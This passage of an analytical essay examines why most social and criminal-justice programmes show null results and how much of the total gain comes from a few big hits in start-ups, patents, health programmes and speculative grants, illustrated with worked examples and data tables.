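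Published benefits of criminal justice programmes have often shrunk under further study. A review of 15 trials of Multisystemic Therapy, a programme for young offenders and their families, found a small average benefit that almost vanished after correction for publication bias. In Hawaii, a probation scheme called HOPE, which punished every violation immediately but mildly, greatly reduced drug use and time in jail. Within a few years there were at least 160 versions of it. When the National Institute of Justice paid for trials at five other sites, the scheme had no detectable benefit. There are exceptions, such as summer jobs for teenagers, which have reduced trouble with the law in several cities.

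Vital City's *Causal Research*, one of several replies to Stevenson in an online magazine, argues that publication bias is a smaller problem for trials than for other research, because trials are expensive and their funders require a report whatever the result. Stevenson partly agrees, and gives this as a reason for relying on trials. The reply also notes that a repeated trial compares the programme with whatever the new city was already doing, so a smaller effect there doesn't prove that the first result was a fluke. That is a good point, but for someone deciding whether to copy a programme, it is still a null result if the programme adds nothing because the city already does something as good.

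A different kind of selection can make null results look more common than they are. Rossi also proposed a "Zinc Law", that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated, because nobody bothers to test one that obviously works. Stevenson notes that researchers seldom try to prove direct effects. A subsidised job plainly gives somebody a job, so researchers study whether that person is still employed two years later. The figures above therefore describe programmes whose benefits were in doubt, and can't be extended to programmes such as feeding hungry people.

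### Do small gains count?

Most of Stevenson's critics in Vital City dispute her interpretation of the counts more than the counts themselves. *The Hubris of Social Scientists* calls her core claim correct and says the problem isn't unique to criminal justice. *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?* also accepts that most reforms have little lasting effect, but objects to transformational change as the standard. Moving police to high-crime places, cleaning up vacant lots and improving street lighting have all made people safer. Even improvements of 5 or 10% are worth having, and small improvements can compound. *Democracy of Evidence* adds that public agencies rarely have the mandate or money for sweeping changes, so they have to work incrementally.

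Small gains can compound into a large one if they all last. Ten successive reductions of 5% cut a problem by 40%. At a success rate of one in four, it would take about 40 attempts to get those ten reductions. Stevenson doubts that they would last, because she thinks stabilising forces tend to push people back towards the path they were already on.

Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* objects that Stevenson relies almost entirely on one survey from 2006. It cites dozens of newer trials with positive results, which the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy listed in its newsletters. But a list of successes, however long, can't show the success rate. The reply is more persuasive about cost and the usefulness of null or harmful results. Text messages that remind people of their court dates are very cheap, so they can be worthwhile even if their effect is modest. Null or harmful results helped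 to end programmes such as D.A.R.E., which taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs, and Scared Straight, which took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime.

Neither side in this dispute offers much support for long shots. If the critics are right, progress comes from many small, reliable gains, and a project's spread of outcomes matters little. However, trials mostly test limited changes that researchers can assign at random, and they almost never include the projects Pace had in mind, such as solving an open research problem.

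### Speculative grants

Nobody can run a trial to see whether a grant made human extinction less likely, so someone has to judge. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) evaluates grants from a fund that supported work on AI safety and other ways of protecting humanity's long-term future. Sempere looked at the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so that every grantee had had about two years to produce something. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

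| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations, and they received about 40% of the money. Sempere describes this as a success rate of "30 to 40%", which is lower than the 48% in the table. Excluding the six grants with little information raises the rate to 65%, and counting all six as successes raises it to 74%. Some of the six may well have succeeded, because when Sempere followed up on a few grantees who had left little trace online, he found that some had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

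Sempere acknowledged that the method was quick. One person searched Google and two web forums for each grantee, without consulting many others, and kept most of the individual verdicts private to avoid hurting people. In the announcement *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers attributes the fund's track record mostly to the judgement of particular people, but doesn't count how many grants succeeded.

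Sempere found the result intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. It could equally mean that the fund was too cautious, since Karnofsky was willing to back projects with a 90% chance of failure. The categories don't show which is true, because they compare each grant with what people expected of it, not with the other grants. One grant could have done more good than the other 22 combined and still count as a single success.

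A grant can also count as a success here without evidence of the kind of effect a trial would measure. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way, which is hard to measure. If they don't, the grant was a null project despite the large audience. The i3 grants show how large the gap between delivery and benefit can be. Of the 148 grantees with finished evaluations, 101 delivered their programme adequately, but only 39 had evidence that it helped pupils. If AI safety grants are at all similar, several of Sempere's eleven successes probably did what they promised without making the long-term future any safer.

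## Why most projects change nothing

A job-training programme may have no effect on employment because its graduates can't find jobs, because they would have found jobs anyway, or because they find jobs and soon lose them. The trial result could be the same in all three cases. The reason matters for the two tails because only some of the things that keep projects from doing good also keep them from doing harm.

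### Stabilising forces

Stevenson compares a social programme to pushing an orange up the side of a bowl. When the pushing stops, the orange rolls back. A programme can give a released prisoner a temporary job and some skills, but whatever made it hard for them to find work before is still there afterwards. Stevenson calls such forces stabilisers. In a cascade, by contrast, a small, well-timed change leads to others. For example, a job helps someone find a home, and a settled home helps them stay off drugs. She thinks stabilisers are common, cascades are rare, and effects depend heavily on the setting.

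As she acknowledges, these terms restate the null results without explaining them. But they imply a pattern that researchers can look for, in which an effect appears and then fades. Job Corps, an American programme for disadvantaged young people, fits this pattern well, because earnings rose for several years and then the gains disappeared. A trial of subsidised jobs for released prisoners in four cities fits less well. The programmes didn't raise ordinary employment even while they were running, so there was no such gain for stabilisers to undo.

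Some lasting effects count against the idea, at least for children. When poor families received help to move to better neighbourhoods, children who moved before they were 13 later earned more and were more likely to go to college. Older children gained nothing and may have done slightly worse. Perhaps stabilisers are weaker early in life, though even the younger children had no fewer arrests.

A programme that works in one place may fail in another, even when researchers repeat it carefully. A trial in Minneapolis suggested that arresting people for minor domestic assaults made them less likely to reoffend, and the Department of Justice encouraged police to adopt the policy. Later trials elsewhere gave inconsistent results, and the seven studies together showed no large effect. Timmerman Report's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Healthcare Delivery Work* (2020) cites the writer Jim Manzi's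 explanation that more causes affect social outcomes than biological ones, so a vaccine that works in one population will probably work in another, but a teaching method may not.

### Feedback and leverage points

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who built computer models of companies and cities, argued in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) that feedback offsets most attempts to change a social system. In his model of a city, cheap housing attracts people who need work and takes up land that employers could have used. People keep arriving until unemployment and crowding make the city no more attractive than anywhere else. He tried four common remedies in the model: providing jobs, training, federal subsidies and low-cost housing. Their effects ranged from neutral to highly damaging.

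A little algebra shows how strong such feedback has to be. Suppose a project pushes an outcome up by u, and the system pushes back by g for every unit the outcome actually moves. The outcome then settles at a change of x, where x = u − gx, so

x = u/(1 + g)

If g is 9, a push of 10 produces a change of 1. If the system instead amplifies the change, as in a cascade, the result is u/(1 − g). The change is then twice the push when g is 0.5 and ten times the push when g is 0.9. Once g reaches 1, the change keeps growing until something else stops it.

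Forrester's evidence came from the models, which he built from assumptions about how people behave rather than by fitting them to data. They show what follows from those assumptions, and other modellers may choose different ones. *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (Jarzynka, 2006) presents an alternative model of the city and compares it with Forrester's using real American housing policies. In the basic run of Forrester's model of the whole world, the quality of life peaked in the 1950s and had fallen far enough by 2020 to stop population growth. In reality, the population was still growing in 2020, and average life expectancy had risen from under 50 years to over 70.

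Feedback can also hide a gain by spreading it out. If new housing draws people into a city until it is as crowded as before, a survey of that city may find no improvement. But the newcomers presumably moved because they expected to be better off, and they left more room in the places they came from.

Forrester thought social systems have a few sensitive points, but that people usually miss them. People learn from everyday experience that causes are close to their effects, as when someone touches a hot stove. In a complex system the cause may be years earlier and in a different place, but people still work on whatever is nearest to the symptom.

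His colleague Donella Meadows developed this into a ranking of twelve kinds of leverage point in her 1999 essay *Leverage Points*. Numbers such as taxes, subsidies and standards came last, although she thought they received nearly all the attention. Information flows ranked higher, rules higher still, then a system's goals and, near the top, the beliefs behind those goals. She illustrated information flows with a group of Dutch houses that differed only in where the electricity meter was. Families who could see the meter in their front hall used about a third less electricity than those with it in the basement. Meadows based the ranking on experience rather than measurement and called it tentative. A change to a number that had a very large effect, such as a limit on lead in petrol, would be evidence against it.

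People can find a strong lever without knowing which way to push it. Forrester believed that they usually push it the wrong way. He thought, for example, that cities should have less cheap housing, not more. Economists who blame high rents on a shortage of homes would push the same lever the other way. If the lever is as strong as Forrester thought, one side is recommending something very harmful.

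Changing a rule can also hurt the people it is meant to help. An essay published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes a rule that gives veterans preference for federal jobs. Officials often apply it to candidates who have passed only a CV check and a self-assessment. Managers therefore receive lists of veterans who may not be able to do the work, and come to assume that veterans are unqualified.

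### Chains of steps

Many projects succeed only if several things go right in turn. To improve health care in prisons, for example, a campaign might have to raise money, hire good staff, win over a legislator and get a law passed. Officials then have to write workable rules, clinics have to follow them, and the new treatment has to make prisoners healthier. If each of the seven steps has a 70% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. Making one step certain raises this only to 12%. The project has an even chance of success only if each step has about a 91% chance.

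Megan Stevenson says in an interview, Social Science Space's *Megan Stevenson on Why Interventions in the Criminal Justice System Don’t Work* (2024), that effects depending on several causal steps are especially hard to predict and control. Drug development has a similar problem. The economist Sherry Glied, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024), notes that fewer than 2% of the drugs academics investigate before human trials reach the market.

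The 8% figure assumes the steps are independent, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose half of all teams have a 95% chance at every step and the other half have a 45% chance. The average chance at each step is still 70%, but about 35% of projects succeed, nearly all of them run by the better teams. A long chain of steps is therefore a much smaller risk for a funder who can recognise those teams.

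Effects also shrink along a causal chain, even when nothing goes wrong. If a programme raises the share of participants with jobs by 20 percentage points, and having a job lowers a person's chance of reoffending by 10 points, the programme lowers reoffending by only 2 points. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, where about half reoffend, a difference has to be at least about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. The programme would probably be counted as a null project, even though it prevented 20 people from reoffending.

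Long chains make the right tail thinner without doing the same to the left, because a project has to complete the whole chain to do its intended good but may do harm partway along. Suppose the prison health law takes money from another service as soon as it passes, which is the fourth step. The campaign has a 24% chance of getting that far and an 8% chance of finishing. So in about 16% of attempts, twice as many as succeed, the other service loses money and prisoners are no healthier.

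### Bottlenecks

A project can do exactly what it promised and still achieve nothing because something else limits the result. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 doses of vaccine a week, families bring in 600 children, and the nurses have time to vaccinate 400. Doubling the number of doses changes nothing, and neither does advertising to bring in more families. Doubling the number of nurses raises the number of children vaccinated from 400 to 600, because only 600 come in.

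Computer engineers use a formula for a milder version of this, Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If one part of a job takes up a share p of the total time, and somebody makes that part s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. The table applies it to an invented employment service that takes 100 days to place someone in work: 60 for background checks, 30 for training and 10 for finding an employer.

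| Improvement | Total days | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| Find an employer ten times as fast | 91 | 1.10 times |
| Cut the training time to zero | 70 | 1.43 times |
| Do background checks twice as fast | 70 | 1.43 times |
| Do background checks ten times as fast | 46 | 2.17 times |

A brilliant invention that made the training instantaneous would save no more time than a modest improvement in the background checks.

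Researchers can look for bottlenecks by testing improvements separately and together. Vital City's optimistic reply to Stevenson proposes a trial in which some neighbourhoods get extra police patrols, some get better street lighting, some get both and some get neither. If the combined effect were much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the lack of each measure had been limiting the effect of the other. If the combined effect only equalled that sum, bottlenecks would be a poor explanation.

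Bottlenecks can also produce hits. Once other people have removed every limit but one, whoever removes the last gets a large result, and the earlier projects look like failures even though the result depended on them. But bottlenecks limit the gain from improving one part of a system while giving little protection against harm, because losing any part the system needs can stop it. In the clinic, extra nurses can add at most 200 vaccinations a week unless something else changes, while losing all the nurses would mean 400 fewer.

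### Similar help elsewhere

According to Stevenson, about a third of the control group in the main Head Start trial went to other preschools. If those preschools were just as good, and everyone offered a Head Start place took it, the measured effect would be two thirds of the effect of going to preschool. A true gain of 0.15 standard deviations would be measured as 0.10. It would be measured as 0.015 only if nine in ten control children went to equally good preschools. The other preschools can therefore explain why Head Start's gains looked small, but probably not why they disappeared.

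This kind of null result can come from a service that works very well. It is a reason not to add another provider, but a government that closed every preschool because of it could do a lot of harm. A new project may also do harm by replacing a better service, but the loss is limited to the difference between the two as long as people can go back.

### Effects that shrink with scale

In Chicago, a counselling programme that taught teenagers to stop and think before reacting cut arrests for violent crime by 45–50% and raised high-school graduation by 12–19%. As the programme grew, the effect on later groups fell almost to zero. The researchers suggested that the newer counsellors were less skilled. The first result may also have been partly luck, since people mostly expand programmes whose early results look good.

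A growing programme soon runs out of the best staff. Suppose a counselling programme hires from 100 candidates whom it can rank perfectly, and their skill follows a normal distribution. The best 10 average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 50 average about 0.8. If the programme's effect is proportional to how far its counsellors' skill exceeds the mean, growing from 10 counsellors to 50 cuts the average effect by more than half.

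Programmes that need no rare skill should keep more of their effect. The summer jobs that kept teenagers out of trouble in several cities are fairly easy to organise, although they didn't raise later wages or improve schooling. Harmful policies may not need rare skill either. A policy of arresting everyone accused of domestic assault is easy to spread and, as Vital City points out, hard to withdraw, because politicians don't want to look soft on crime.

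### Is poor implementation to blame?

Some of Stevenson's critics think the programmes are better than the results suggest. In Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation*, the director of the National Institute of Justice proposes an addition to Rossi's metallic laws: the less deliberately people implement a programme, the more likely it is to have no net effect. A scheme that lets prisoners go out to work could fail because of lockdowns or a lack of transport, and an evaluator who ignored these problems might wrongly conclude that such schemes don't work. The proposed remedy is for researchers to tell staff about problems during the trial so that staff can fix them.

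Poor implementation can't explain every failure, though. *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, by the economist Jeffrey Liebman in Vital City, lists admired programmes that showed little or no effect despite close attention to delivery. One gave intensive help to frequently hospitalised patients in Camden, New Jersey. Their readmissions fell sharply, but so did the control group's, probably because patients joined the trial when they were unusually ill. At least 62 programmes funded by i3 education grants were delivered adequately but showed no evidence of benefit, although some of their evaluations were weak.

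The implementation argument is also of limited use to a funder, because a programme that works only with exceptional staff, low caseloads and a cooperative prison governor will have no effect in most places that adopt it. Better delivery would turn some ineffective projects into successes, but it would also increase the damage from harmful ones.

### Why null projects continue

The criminologist Aaron Chalfin argues in Vital City that social programmes need evaluation to show whether they work, as profit does for businesses, but that a programme's effect is much harder to measure than profit. Evaluations are also rare. Buck and McGee point out in *Why Government Needs More Randomized Controlled Trials* (2015) that American governments run thousands of social programmes and know very little about whether they work.

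Closing programmes that have no effect can greatly raise the share that work. Suppose a government starts 100 programmes a year, each lasting 20 years, and a quarter of them work while the rest have no effect. At any time it is running 2,000 programmes, of which 500 work. If it could identify the ones with no effect and close them after two years, it would be running 650, and the same 500 would make up 77% of the total, even though new programmes would fail as often as before.

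Few of the people involved in a project have much reason to check whether it worked. The Niskanen Center essay says that legislators gain status from new laws and pay little attention to how the old ones turned out. Researchers have reason to avoid null results, which are hard to publish. Liebman says that organisations with an official "evidence-based" label are often reluctant to change their programmes because they might lose the label. None of this limits harm, since a government that can't tell which of its programmes do nothing will probably also miss some that make things slightly worse.

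### Levers that people have already pulled

Glied gives a more cheerful reason for the null results. Most social problems are old, and so are most of the methods for dealing with them. "Our forebears were not all fools", she writes, so if a simple method worked well, people would probably have adopted it long ago and would now take it for granted. Stevenson similarly argues that individuals have already done the best they can with what they have, and that the barriers that remain are the ones they couldn't overcome.

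In *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World*, a reply to Stevenson, Pyle (2023) doubts that anyone has searched well enough to know. Researchers can test only what is affordable and ethical and what officials will allow, and officials who like the present system may refuse to test whatever would change it most. He mentions removing lead from old housing, which looks promising in other kinds of research but has hardly been tested in trials. If one programme in 100 had a large effect, and researchers chose programmes at random, 122 trials would include none of these 29% of the time. If it were one in 1,000, the figure would be 89%. Stevenson said in the interview that the best criticism she had heard was similar, that most things fail but a few work, and researchers should keep looking.

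The argument about old levers is weakest where the means are new, as with text messages about court dates, which nobody could send in 1950. It also hardly applies to Pace's examples, since an open research problem is one that nobody has solved yet.

Where earlier generations did get close to the best arrangement, small projects do little either way and large ones are mostly harmful. Suppose, for example, that the loss from setting prison sentences at the wrong length is the square of the distance from the best length. If the present length is 1 unit away from the best, moving 1 unit in the right direction gains 1. Moving 10 units in the right direction overshoots and loses 80, and moving 10 in the wrong direction loses 120.

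### Do the same forces block harm?

Stabilising feedback is the mechanism that supports Pace most. In the formula u/(1 + g), with g = 9, a push of −10 produces a change of −1, just as a push of 10 produces a change of 1. Some evidence suggests that real stabilisers also work in both directions. Some judges are more severe than others, so similar defendants sometimes receive quite different sentences by luck. Stevenson reports that in most studies of such cases, the extra time in prison has little effect on whether people reoffend. She still counts the extra time as a harm, because a person who spends another eight months in prison has lost those months whatever happens later.

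Stabilisers thus limit the later consequences of a harm but don't undo the direct harm, such as the deaths from arsenic poisoning in Bangladesh. They give the most protection when a project is small and its direct effects are mild, as with a tutoring scheme. Stevenson notes that even for these projects, the trials that can't rule out small gains can't rule out small losses either.

The protection also depends on the size of the push. Pyle suggests that the sides of Stevenson's bowl may not be infinitely high, so a hard enough push could send the orange over the edge to settle somewhere else. Suppose pushes are normally distributed with an average of 0, and a push of more than 10 in the good direction produces a lasting improvement. The table shows how often pushes produce lasting improvement, and how often they produce lasting harm if the edge on the bad side is equally far away or half as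 far.

| Spread of pushes | Lasting improvement | Lasting harm, edge at −10 | Lasting harm, edge at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 10 | 16% | 16% | 31% |

With a spread of 2, almost everything is a null project, and lasting harm is very rare. Increasing the spread, as Pace advised, produces more lasting improvements, but at least as much lasting harm. The last column may be realistic for things like public trust, which are easier to destroy than to build. Someone who can predict the direction of a push will do better than the table shows, but that is difficult for large reforms. Stevenson says people attempting systemic reform are "flying half-blind", because nobody can test the reform on a small scale first.

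In another reply that Conversable Economist quotes, the economists Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig call bold reform without evidence "a giant leap into the unknown". They prefer to make large changes gradually, and give compulsory schooling as an example. Massachusetts made school compulsory in 1852 and Mississippi, the last state to do so, in 1918, so most states could see how the policy had worked elsewhere before adopting it.

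## How much of the total gain comes from a few projects

If most projects change little, the case for long shots depends on how much the exceptions achieve. The best measurements come from business, where investors and inventors record what each project earned.

### Start-ups

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) looks at American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but these produced about half of the total gross return. Kerr and colleagues had to assume many of the final values because the data were missing, but the result hardly changed when they tried other assumptions. They also cite data from eleven early-stage investment firms, where 64% of investments lost money and 8% produced about 60% of the return.

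One successful investment can cover the losses on many failed ones. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and by 2005 the investment was worth over $4 billion, or about 320 times as much. An investor in a start-up can't lose more than the stake, so these figures describe a right tail and can't show whether there is a left one.

### Patents and drugs

The value of inventions is even more unequal. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared several collections of inventions and young companies. The table shows the share of each collection's total value that came from its top tenth.

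| Collection | Number | Share held by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| German patents renewed for the full term | 772 | 88% |
| Groups of patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% |
| Groups of patents licensed by six American universities | 350–466 a year | 92–93% |
| Venture capital investments, first sample | 383 | 62% |
| Venture capital investments, second sample | 670 | 59% |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% |
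| New drugs of the early 1980s | 66 | 48% |

The German figure comes from surveys and interviews with patent owners. The economist Ariel Pakes had earlier found less concentration, according to *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements*. He estimated that the top tenth of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany, while the bottom half held about 2%, 3% and 7%. Pakes inferred these values from whether owners kept paying renewal fees. An owner will renew a patent worth a million marks as readily as one worth a billion, so this method is poor at showing how much the best patents differ in value. Both methods measure a patent's value to its owner, which can be far more than its impact if a rival would soon have made the same invention.

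A high failure rate alone doesn't produce this much inequality. Scherer and colleagues used data on research projects at 16 large companies. Of these projects, 57% met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those made an adequate return, so about 27% got through all three stages. But when the researchers simulated projects with similar odds and equal potential profits, the top tenth earned only 24% of the total. Their more detailed simulations suggest that potential profits were very unequal. At least for commercial inventions, this fits Ngo's view that choosing the right goal matters more than using a risky method.

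### Health and social programmes

For projects that aim to do good, the nearest equivalent is cost-effectiveness. The philosopher Toby Ord looked at about 100 health programmes in the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, which is also the source of the data in Cotton-Barratt's chart. He found that if each programme received the same amount of money, the top fifth would produce about 80% of the benefit.

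*How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, checks whether this pattern holds elsewhere. The table's last column is calculated from the paper's reported averages and again assumes equal spending on every programme.

| Collection | Average of the best 2.5%, compared with the median | Share of benefits from the best quarter |
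|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries, second edition | 52 times | 86% |
| Health in developing countries, third edition | 38 times | 82% |
| Public health in Britain | 120 times | about 90% |
| American social policies with positive results | 68 times | 85% |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220 times | 95% |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 times | 71% |
| Education in Britain | 2.3 times | 48% |

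Gains are slightly less concentrated in the third edition than in the one Ord used, but the pattern is much the same. In the second edition, about 60 of the 107 programmes barely rise above zero on a chart scaled to fit the best ones. The middle column is less reliable for small collections. For example, the education data for poorer countries cover only 41 programmes, so the best 2.5% is a single programme.

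The spread is smaller for British education than for the other rows. 80,000 Hours suggests that this is because the programmes were more alike and because most of the estimates combine many studies, which removes some of the random error. If error explains part of the difference, it is probably inflating the spread in the other rows.

### Government policies

*A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) compares 133 American policies from the past half-century. It scores each policy by dividing what the recipients would be willing to pay for it by its net cost to the government, including later changes in taxes and benefits. Giving somebody a dollar scores 1 if it doesn't change their behaviour. Most policies for adults scored between 0.5 and 2, while spending on the health and education of low-income children scored above 5 on average. Some policies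 repaid their whole cost through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, which makes their score infinite. Four expansions of children's health insurance returned an average of $1.78 to the government for each dollar spent.

These scores exaggerate the right tail, because dividing by a very small net cost gives a very large number. Perry Preschool scored about 44 and Abecedarian, another early education programme, scored 12. The government recovered 92% of its spending on Perry and 78% of its spending on Abecedarian, leaving net costs of 8 and 22 cents per dollar. Multiplying the scores by these costs gives benefits of about $3.50 per dollar spent at Perry and $2.60 at Abecedarian, a much smaller gap than the one between their scores.

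For the same reason, nobody can add up the 133 scores to find the top tenth's share. A single infinite score would make the total infinite. The scores still show which kinds of policy tend to do well, although individual estimates can be very uncertain. For the 1981 cut in the top rate of income tax, the plausible range runs from 1 to infinity. The Living Library's *Policy Impacts* describes an online library whose creators want evaluators to adopt this measure as a standard, because evaluators now use such varied methods that policies are hard to compare.

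### The Pareto formula

A simple formula shows how concentration depends on the heaviness of the tail. In a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, the share of projects worth more than x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible value. The number a is lower when the tail is heavier. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives how much of the total the best projects hold. Those worth more than x make up a fraction p = (m/x)^a of all projects, and they hold (m/x)^(a − 1) of the total value. Combining the two expressions to remove x gives

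share held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

If a is 1.5, the exponent is one third. The top 1% of projects then account for the cube root of 0.01, or about 22%, of the total gain. The table gives other cases, with a lognormal distribution in the last row for comparison.

| Distribution | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 3 | 34% | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 45% | 32% | 10% | 3% |
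| Power law, a = 1.5 | 58% | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| Power law, a = 1.16 | 80% | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.68 | 80% | 65% | 26% | 8% |

In the start-up data from Kerr and colleagues, 6% of companies produced half the return, which corresponds to a value of about 1.3 for a. The two venture capital samples in Scherer and colleagues' study give nearly the same value. If the formula held even for the highest returns, the top 1% of start-ups would produce roughly a third of the total.

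The formula works only when a is greater than 1, because at 1 or below the distribution has no finite average. Any real set of projects has an average, but it doesn't settle on a value as the set grows, since sooner or later a new hit is large enough to move it substantially. When Scherer and colleagues fitted a power law to roughly the top quarter of each collection, a was below 1 for every collection except the drugs.

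Their study illustrates how unstable the average can be. They imagined investing $1,000 in each of 110 high-technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995, 35 of the companies had dropped off the stock exchange, but the portfolio was worth $534,580. The same money in the Nasdaq index would have grown to $501,908. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, made up 39% of the portfolio's final value. But they had originally missed Microsoft, where $1,000 would have become $129,958. Adding it increases the portfolio's lead over the index from about 7% to 31%.

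Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, concluded that governments should judge technology programmes by their few big successes rather than by how many projects fail. They also warned that supporting many projects doesn't remove the risk, because the overall result still depends heavily on the largest successes.

### Power law or lognormal?

Often we can't tell which of these distributions a set of projects follows. On a chart with logarithmic scales, a power law's tail is a straight line and a lognormal's is a gentle curve, which looks almost straight over a limited range. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution (which has a much thinner tail), and all three looked roughly straight on such a chart.

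They then developed a better test, which measures how far the data lie from the best-fitting power law and compares that distance with the distances for many artificial samples drawn from a power law. With 100 observations or fewer, even this test couldn't rule out a power law for any of the three samples. Several of the collections above are about that size, including both sets of drugs and the health programmes that Ord used.

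Larger samples often don't settle whether a distribution is a power law or a lognormal. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 real datasets that people had suggested followed power laws, such as the sizes of cities and the death tolls of wars. They rejected the power law in seven cases and found it truly convincing in only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The lognormal remained possible for nearly all 24.

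The choice between the power law and the lognormal matters for predicting hits larger than any in the data, but not for deciding whether a few projects dominate. In the last two rows of the table, the top fifth of projects account for 80% of the total gain under both. But the top 0.1% account for 39% under the power law and 8% under the lognormal. A project 10,000 times as valuable as the median would be about one in 87,000 under the power law and one in 45 million under the lognormal. A funder who justifies long shots by the possibility of such a project is relying on odds that can't be estimated from a few hundred past projects.

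### The failures missing from the list

Lists of great philanthropic successes are even weaker evidence, because they leave out the failures. A grant that does 1,000 times as much good as an ordinary use of the money makes up for several hundred equally large grants that do nothing, but not for 5,000, and a list of successes doesn't show how many grants failed.

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford proposed adding up the good done by the biggest hits of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, then dividing it by everything those foundations had spent. Hurford offered $1,500 for an answer and later raised this to $2,000. By August 2017 the plan had failed because most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist typically started after 2000. The evidence for hits-based giving therefore still lacks its most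 important figure, the total return on all the money spent.

Collections of cost-effectiveness estimates have a milder version of this problem, since they tend to leave out hopeless programmes. They also leave out some of the best programmes. 80,000 Hours points out that the data rarely cover scientific research or lobbying, which have produced many of philanthropy's largest successes. These omissions make it hard to tell whether the measured right tail is too long or too short.

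### Can anyone pick the hits in advance?

As in Tomasik's lottery example, a wide spread of results doesn't prove that some projects were better bets than others. Ord roughly estimates that eradicating smallpox has saved lives at about $25 each, but the campaign could have failed, so it was a less certain bargain when it began.

Venture capitalists have strong reasons to spot hits early, but they don't seem to be very good at it. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one large, successful firm gave each investment when they first made it. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. Investments that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed.

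But the firm had chosen to fund all of these companies, so the scores don't measure how well it weeded out bad ones. Evaluators can do much better when projects span the full range of quality. Canada's Inventor's Assistance Program rated inventions for a small fee, and many inventors carried on after a bad rating. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none of those with the lowest rating did. Recognising hopeless projects is apparently much easier than telling a moderate success from a big one.

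A public policy's category helps predict how well it will do. A legislator who knew only that a policy paid for poor children's health or education could have expected it to do better than most. But Hendren and Sprung-Keyser found low scores for youth job training and for college subsidies that didn't lead students to get more education.

Funders can also test a project early and stop if the result is bad, which can make a project with an expected loss worth trying. Kerr and colleagues describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, for an expected loss of $10. Suppose an early experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after the $110 cost. Since the funder has a one in ten chance of that gain and otherwise stops without spending the $110,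 the experiment is worth paying for if it costs less than $89.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that investors have shifted towards giving a little money to more start-ups and abandoning more of them. This has favoured ideas that people can test quickly and cheaply over complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less. Many charitable long shots resemble the complex technologies. For example, a grant meant to change a country's laws in 20 years may produce no useful evidence in its first two.

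### The optimiser's curse

Someone who picks the project with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed. Suppose ten projects are each worth 100, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 30. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 146 on average, but the chosen project will deliver 100. This effect, known as the optimiser's curse, occurs even when the estimates are unbiased, because choosing the highest one favours projects whose errors happen to be positive.

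If every estimate is equally uncertain, the project with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though it is not as good as it looks. The curse is worse when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose five of the projects are well studied, with errors of 10, and five are speculative, with errors of 60. All ten are still worth 100, but a speculative project will have the highest estimate about 93% of the time. A person looking for hits is therefore likely to choose poorly understood projects.

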